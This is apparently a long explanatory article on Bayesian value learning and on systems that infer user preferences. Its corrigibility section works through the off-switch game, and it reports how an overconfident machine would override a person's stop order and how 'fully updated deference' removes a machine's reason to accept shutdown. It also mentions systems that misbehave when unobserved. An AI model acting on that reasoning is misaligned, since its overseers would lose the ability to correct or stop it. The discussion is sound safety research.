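Several of these gaps are among the research problems that the UK AI Security Institute wants to fund. Through its Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million, the institute is seeking methods to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to find by random testing. If a model behaves dangerously once in a million runs, testers need about three million random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A method that uses knowledge of the model's internals might need far fewer. Such methods matter most for a system that misbehaves only when it predicts that its supervisors won't notice.

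The fund also asks for work on Bengio's Scientist AI, including what language its prior should use and how to keep hypotheses consistent with one another. Networks can be trained to propose hypotheses in proportion to a target score, but nobody knows an efficient way to measure how closely they match it, because researchers cannot easily draw samples from the target distribution for comparison. A reader could therefore understand every hypothesis such a network proposed and still not know whether the network's probabilities were right.

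Its third request is for partly formal reasoning, between ordinary prose and a full probabilistic program. A language model might number its claims, define its main terms and mark which claims support others. It could then revise one claim without rewriting the whole argument, and a reader who rejected a claim could see which conclusions depended on it. This would take less work than building a complete world model and could cover subjects for which nobody can supply sensible likelihoods.

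## Learning what people value with an explicit distribution over goals

Good likelihoods are hard to supply for some subjects, including what people want. Value learning tries to infer what people want from their choices, words or corrections, usually with likelihoods taken from a simple theory of how people choose. The subject also matters for safety. Some researchers expect that a system unsure of what people want will let people correct it, but this depends on how the system represents its uncertainty.

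### How a choice becomes evidence about a goal

Value learning as inference has three parts: a prior over goals, a model of how a person with each goal would choose, and the posterior that follows from the person's actual choices. The flight assistant has all three, but its likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3 came from nowhere in particular. Most researchers derive such numbers from the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

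P(choice a | goal) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β × U(b))

U(a) is the value of option a to someone with that goal, and the sum runs over all the options on offer. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people pick what is best for them. Suppose a price-minded user values the cheap flight 1 unit more than the fast one, and a speed-minded user values it 0.61 units less. A β of 1.39 then gives the familiar 0.8 and 0.3. Other values of β give different beliefs from the same choices:

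| β | Price-minded user picks cheap | Speed-minded user picks cheap | P(price-minded) after one cheap choice | After cheap, cheap, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.595 | 0.585 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.727 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.874 | 0.724 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 | Undefined |

If β is 0, people choose at random, so their choices provide no evidence about what they value. If β is infinite, they never make a mistake, so a user's switch from cheap to fast has zero probability under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule can't produce a posterior.

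Inverse planning applies the same idea to a series of actions. The system works out what a person would plan to do under each possible goal, then assigns higher probability to the goals whose plans fit what the person did. When the goal is a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

### What people say and what they choose

People also talk about what they want. Suppose a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive one available. The choice fits both a preference for JetBlue and a preference for expensive flights, but the wording suggests the user likes JetBlue, because they could have asked for "the expensive one".

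Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that uses both kinds of evidence. It assumes that people choose their words partly to point at a flight and partly to describe their preferences:

P(words | goal) = α × P(words as a pointer | goal) + (1 − α) × P(words as a description | goal)

In an invented version of the JetBlue case, JetBlue fans and other users would both use these words to point at the flight half the time, but 80 per cent of fans would use them to describe their tastes, compared with 30 per cent of other users. With α at 0.5, the likelihoods are 0.65 for fans and 0.40 for other users, and the probability that the user is a JetBlue fan rises from 0.5 to 0.619.

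To test the model, the researchers paired crowd workers. One received a set of weights on eight flight features and described the flight they wanted, and the other had to book it. The model then used the inferred weights to pick the best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. It was right 52.8 per cent of the time when it treated words only as pointers, 57.8 per cent when it treated them only as descriptions, and 59.1 per cent when it combined the two. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the rest, would give 60.2 per cent accuracy.

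Descriptions helped most in the early rounds. Later, the choices helped more, because people kept mentioning the same strong preferences while each new choice revealed something about all eight features. The test used the 91 games with the highest player scores, and the players described preferences the researchers had assigned them, so real travellers' preferences may well be harder to infer.

### Instructions as part of a plan

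A person who asks "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys expects the listener to know which one. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that handles such requests by inferring the speaker's goal.

CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and that an instruction mentions a few important steps of it. A planner works out the joint plan for each possible goal. The softmax rule allows for mistakes, and a prior covers the unknown β. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to use their exact words to ask for those steps. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with evidence from the person's movements, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the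 goals.

The assistant has to exclude its own behaviour from the evidence when it infers the person's goal. If it has stood still so far and treats its inaction as part of the person's plan, it may infer that the person chose a goal that requires no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems. In the table, "right help" is the share of chosen keys and doors that were correct.

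| Method | Puzzles: probability given to true goal | Puzzles: right help | Household: probability given to true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, prompted directly | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

One puzzle shows why the assistant, CLIPS, benefits from keeping several goals in mind. The person asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, which helps whichever of those gems the person wants.

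GPT-4V scored barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, but it is an old model and saw only the last frame of each scene. The simulated person also followed a joint plan of the kind that CLIPS assumes. CLIPS lists every goal, which is infeasible when there are many, and it cannot ask a question when the goal is unclear.

### Letting a Bayesian model choose the questions

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPEN, a system that asks people questions to learn which news articles they like. GPT-4 lists ten features of articles, such as whether they discuss science, and ranks them by importance. A particle filter tracks a distribution over the user's weight on each feature. OPEN uses this distribution to pick the most informative of 990 possible comparisons between two pairs of features, and GPT-4 turns that comparison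 into an ordinary question with example articles. OPEN then updates the distribution from the user's answer, using the softmax rule.

About 40 people tried each version, answering questions for five minutes and then choosing between articles in 15 pairs. OPEN predicted these choices better than a version in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons. It also predicted them better than GPT-4 did from OPEN's questions and answers, which is a direct comparison with in-context learning. Another alternative was the method from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), in which a language model asks open-ended questions and makes the predictions. These questions gave GPT-4 much more useful information than comparisons did, but OPEN still predicted better overall.

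People's own rankings of the features poorly predicted which articles they chose. The exact weights mattered, and people find weights much harder to state than rankings.

Two newer systems keep this division of labour but learn about people from data. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey of American investors and accepts free text and stated rules as well as comparisons. Its performance was measured by regret, which is how much less a recommended portfolio is worth to a client than the best one available. Averaged over five kinds of simulated client, GUIDE's regret after one question was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. By the fifth question, GUIDE's regret had fallen to 0.038, over 90 per cent below OPEN's. However, GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and OPEN on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and the clients' hidden preferences had the same linear form that both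 systems assume.

The other system, CAPE, learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE infers that formal definitions are probably welcome and asks about those next. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores answers on a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply based on the user's full profile. The table averages the paper's four subjects.

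| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to ask questions | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of other users, no questions | 75.5 |
| CAPE, five questions | 80.8 |

The third row matters as much as the gap between CAPE and reinforcement learning, which Bose and colleagues stress. Knowing what people generally want for a given task yielded 75.5 points without any questions, and the Bayesian questioning added another 5.3. The prompted model had no access to the other users' profiles, so its low score does not show that in-context inference fails when it has the same information.

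### Why uncertainty could keep a system correctable

The safety argument begins with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between a person and a machine. Both are rewarded by the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine therefore does best by learning what the person wants, and it has no separate goal to protect. Researchers now call this an assistance game, and CLIPS approximately solves one.

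*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same researchers, asks when such a machine would let the person switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and p is above one half. Acting immediately is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The machine can instead defer to a person who allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Deferring is worth p, because the bad outcome becomes 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

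p − (2p − 1) = 1 − p

At p = 0.6, the gain is 0.4. The gain is never negative, so a machine that is at all unsure has a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a rule requiring it. This gain is another example of the value of information, where the information comes from the person's decision.

But the gain from deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. At a p of 0.99 it is only 0.01, so if the delay or bother of deferring lowers the payoff by 0.02, the machine should act without asking. When the stakes are higher, the machine still has reason to defer at higher levels of confidence. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −1, the gain at 0.99 is 1, which would justify quite a lot of bother.

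The person may also make mistakes. If they judge correctly with probability q, deferring is worth p + q − 1, which is q − p more than acting. The machine therefore defers only if it thinks the person is more likely to judge correctly than the action is to be good. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.95, an order to stop lowers the machine's probability that the action is good only to 0.839. The action still has an expected value of 0.68, so a machine that maximises expected value would override the order.

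### When the machine is confident and wrong

Overriding a mistaken order is harmless if the 0.99 is correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) objects that the argument relies on the machine having a correct model of human values. He gives examples in which an error in that model removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Suppose the machine computes a p of 0.99, but actions like this one turn out well only 60 per cent of the time. If deferring carries a penalty of 0.02, the machine calculates an expected value of 0.98 for acting and 0.97 for deferring to an accurate person, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 0.20 and deferring 0.58, so the machine stops deferring when the person's correction would be worth most. Such a p is easy to reach when the right hypothesis is missing, as with the user who cared about legroom, or when small biases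 compound.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that uncertainty about people's values would make a machine defer to them only for a while, even if its prior is correct. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine eventually learns most of what it can from its evidence. After that, a person reaching for the off switch gives it little new information, so it has no further reason to comply. Even before then, it may find that it can learn as much by watching people as by letting them stop it, and get more done in the meantime.

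A machine that has really learned what people want no longer needs correcting, but this reply is of little use because nobody outside the machine can tell real knowledge from the false confidence in Carey's examples. A better reply is that people's wants change, so the machine should never become certain. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that a preference has changed to something the machine can't predict, a p of 0.99 falls to about 0.966 after a month without new evidence. The machine then keeps some incentive to ask, but its designers have to choose the rate of change correctly, and it could also keep p high by observing people constantly.

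Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works, even if the rest of the model is faulty. For instance, an error in the prior would not affect a switch that cuts the power regardless of p. This approach gives up the original appeal of the argument, which was that a machine would have its own reasons to accept correction. It still seems safer, provided the machine cannot tamper with the switch.

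### The same behaviour, opposite values

More data about people's choices does not necessarily reveal their values. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann point out that behaviour results from two unknowns, what people value and how they turn values into choices. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

Under the softmax rule, users with different values can make the same choices. A user who values the cheap flight 1 unit more than the alternative, with a β of 1.39, picks it 80 per cent of the time. So does a user who values it 1 unit *less* and has a β of −1.39, which means they tend to pick what is worse for them. A third user has no preference but habitually clicks the cheap flight four times in five. No number of choices can separate these explanations, even though the first user would be glad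 of a cheap booking and the second would not.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd explanations of people's behavior are about as simple as the sensible one, so researchers can't settle on the sensible one by taking the simplest, as scientists often do when explanations fit equally well. Someone has to add an assumption about human nature, for example that people mostly choose what is good for them.

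The usual way to add it is to fix β at a positive number and assume that all mistakes are random, but real mistakes often have a pattern. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse mathematically how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard choice models before the inferred values become wrong. Some departures are mild. For example, if β is too high for every choice, the flight assistant becomes overconfident, but the evidence still favours the same conclusion.

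Other departures reverse the conclusion. Suppose the fast flight is on the second page of results, and half the time users don't look there, so they take the cheap one. A speed-minded user will then pick the cheap flight about 13 times out of 20. From those 20 choices, an assistant that assumes users always saw both flights computes a probability of 0.982 that this user is price-minded, while one with the correct model of what users saw computes 0.011.

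Richer models of choice can fix faults that their designers have thought of. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature in each question its own rationality parameter, so a feature that barely influenced an answer need not count as evidence of what the person values. Reddy, Dragan and Levine infer people's mistaken beliefs along with their goals, assuming that people act sensibly given how they believe the world works. They tested this method in simulation and with 12 people. However, both approaches add unknowns that must be estimated from the same data.

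People can also correct the inference directly. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), the system shows the person plain statements of what it would infer from each choice, and the person affirms, removes or changes them. A user who never saw the second page could delete "you prefer cheap flights". These corrections provide evidence beyond ordinary behaviour, but the method still assumes that people know what they want and mean what they say. Handa and colleagues' finding about people's rankings is a reason to doubt that people know what they want.

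### What a language model knows about people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, regret and consider a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann find that behaviour does not provide this kind of knowledge. xuan is optimistic because people from similar cultures share similar priors over a vast space of goals and can infer one another's goals quickly. A prior from a language model could give a machine some of the same advantage.

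The damage from a bad prior depends on where it enters the model. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a student being price-minded. Two fast choices lower this to 0.42, so evidence corrects the error quickly. In OPEN, the language model's ranking also sets how widely each weight can vary, and the width for the last feature is at most a tenth of the width for the first. If a user cares intensely about a feature GPT-4 ranked last, OPEN would need far more answers to infer this. If GPT-4 left the feature out of its list of ten, OPEN could not infer the preference from any number of answers.

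Tiwari and colleagues object that nobody can audit or correct a link between a subject and its features if that link exists only in a language model's weights. GUIDE therefore takes its prior from rules that a program finds in the survey, such as the rule that cryptocurrency owners tend to tolerate risk. A developer reads each rule as an English sentence and can edit or drop it before it affects anyone. Making the assumption visible is an improvement, but it can still be unfair to a cautious client who happens to own cryptocurrency. Bose and colleagues also warn that preferences learned from a population can carry its social biases.

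A language model seems to be a good source of candidate goals but a poor source of final probabilities for them. The system can recover from the model's mistakes about probabilities if designers keep the prior broad. If the model omits a goal, the system needs a way to add it during the conversation, which GUIDE has and OPEN lacks.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All these systems could work as designed and still learn the wrong thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Zhi-Xuan wrote with three colleagues, argues that preferences don't adequately represent values. People's preferences can be incomplete or inconsistent, and a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that are agreed on by the people it affects.

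xuan had raised part of this objection earlier. A reward function over whole histories can represent almost anything a person might care about, but that doesn't mean a machine will learn it from examples. Promises are one case. A traveller who has promised to be at a wedding by noon is not trading punctuality against price, and an assistant that fits weights to the traveller's past bookings might conclude that a saving of $300 makes up for arriving at two.

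Much of this is an objection to linear weights, not to a distribution over goals. A hypothesis can be a set of weights, but it can also be a plan, a commitment or a rule such as "must arrive by noon". CLIPS infers goals together with plans, and GUIDE keeps firm rules alongside its weights and removes any portfolio that breaks one.

The part about social roles is harder to answer. A posterior over a user's wishes will not contain a booking assistant's obligations to the airline, other passengers or the user's employer, because those obligations are not facts about the user's wishes. A module could hold probabilities over norms instead, but then someone has to decide what counts as evidence for a norm. Inferring the probability of a norm is also a different process from reaching agreement among the people affected, and cannot replace it.

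### Inferring wishes from the conversation alone

Most assistants have no module that keeps an explicit distribution over the user's goals. The language model reads the conversation and responds to what the user seems to want. This approach needs no fixed features or choice rules, and the user can explain about the wedding in one sentence.

The measured comparisons mostly favour explicit inference, but they are weak evidence about current models. Another comparison comes from *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shopping assistant that estimates how likely the user's latest remark would be if they wanted an item and if they did not. For example, "Any other options?" is more likely from someone who dislikes the jeans on display. On one benchmark, the assistant's first suggestion was right 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.9 per cent without the Bayesian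 step and 29.2 per cent for GPT-4o with examples in its context. The comparison with and without the Bayesian step is fairer, because the researchers had trained their system on the task but had not trained GPT-4o on it.

The most recent language model in these comparisons came closer. The unaided models included Claude Opus 4.7, and GUIDE reached its lowest regret faster than they did for two of the five kinds of client but was only competitive for the other three. With real people, Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuned networks beat their exact Bayesian assistant. However, Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which 29 per cent of frontier models' attempts to ask about preferences led to worse answers than a generic reply. Deciding when to ask and what to ask remains the stronger reason to use a module.

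Neither approach ensures that the system defers to the user. A language model that is confident a user wants a file deleted may delete it without asking, just as a module would if it assigned that goal a probability of 0.99. Developers can require confirmation before any irreversible action, however the system infers what the user wants.

A stated probability can also be checked against how users respond. If a system acts without asking whenever p is 0.99, about 10 in every 1,000 of those actions should be unwelcome. If users object to 400, the system is overconfident and should start asking again. Developers can run the same check on a language model that states its confidence, but a module makes the cause of overconfidence easier to find.
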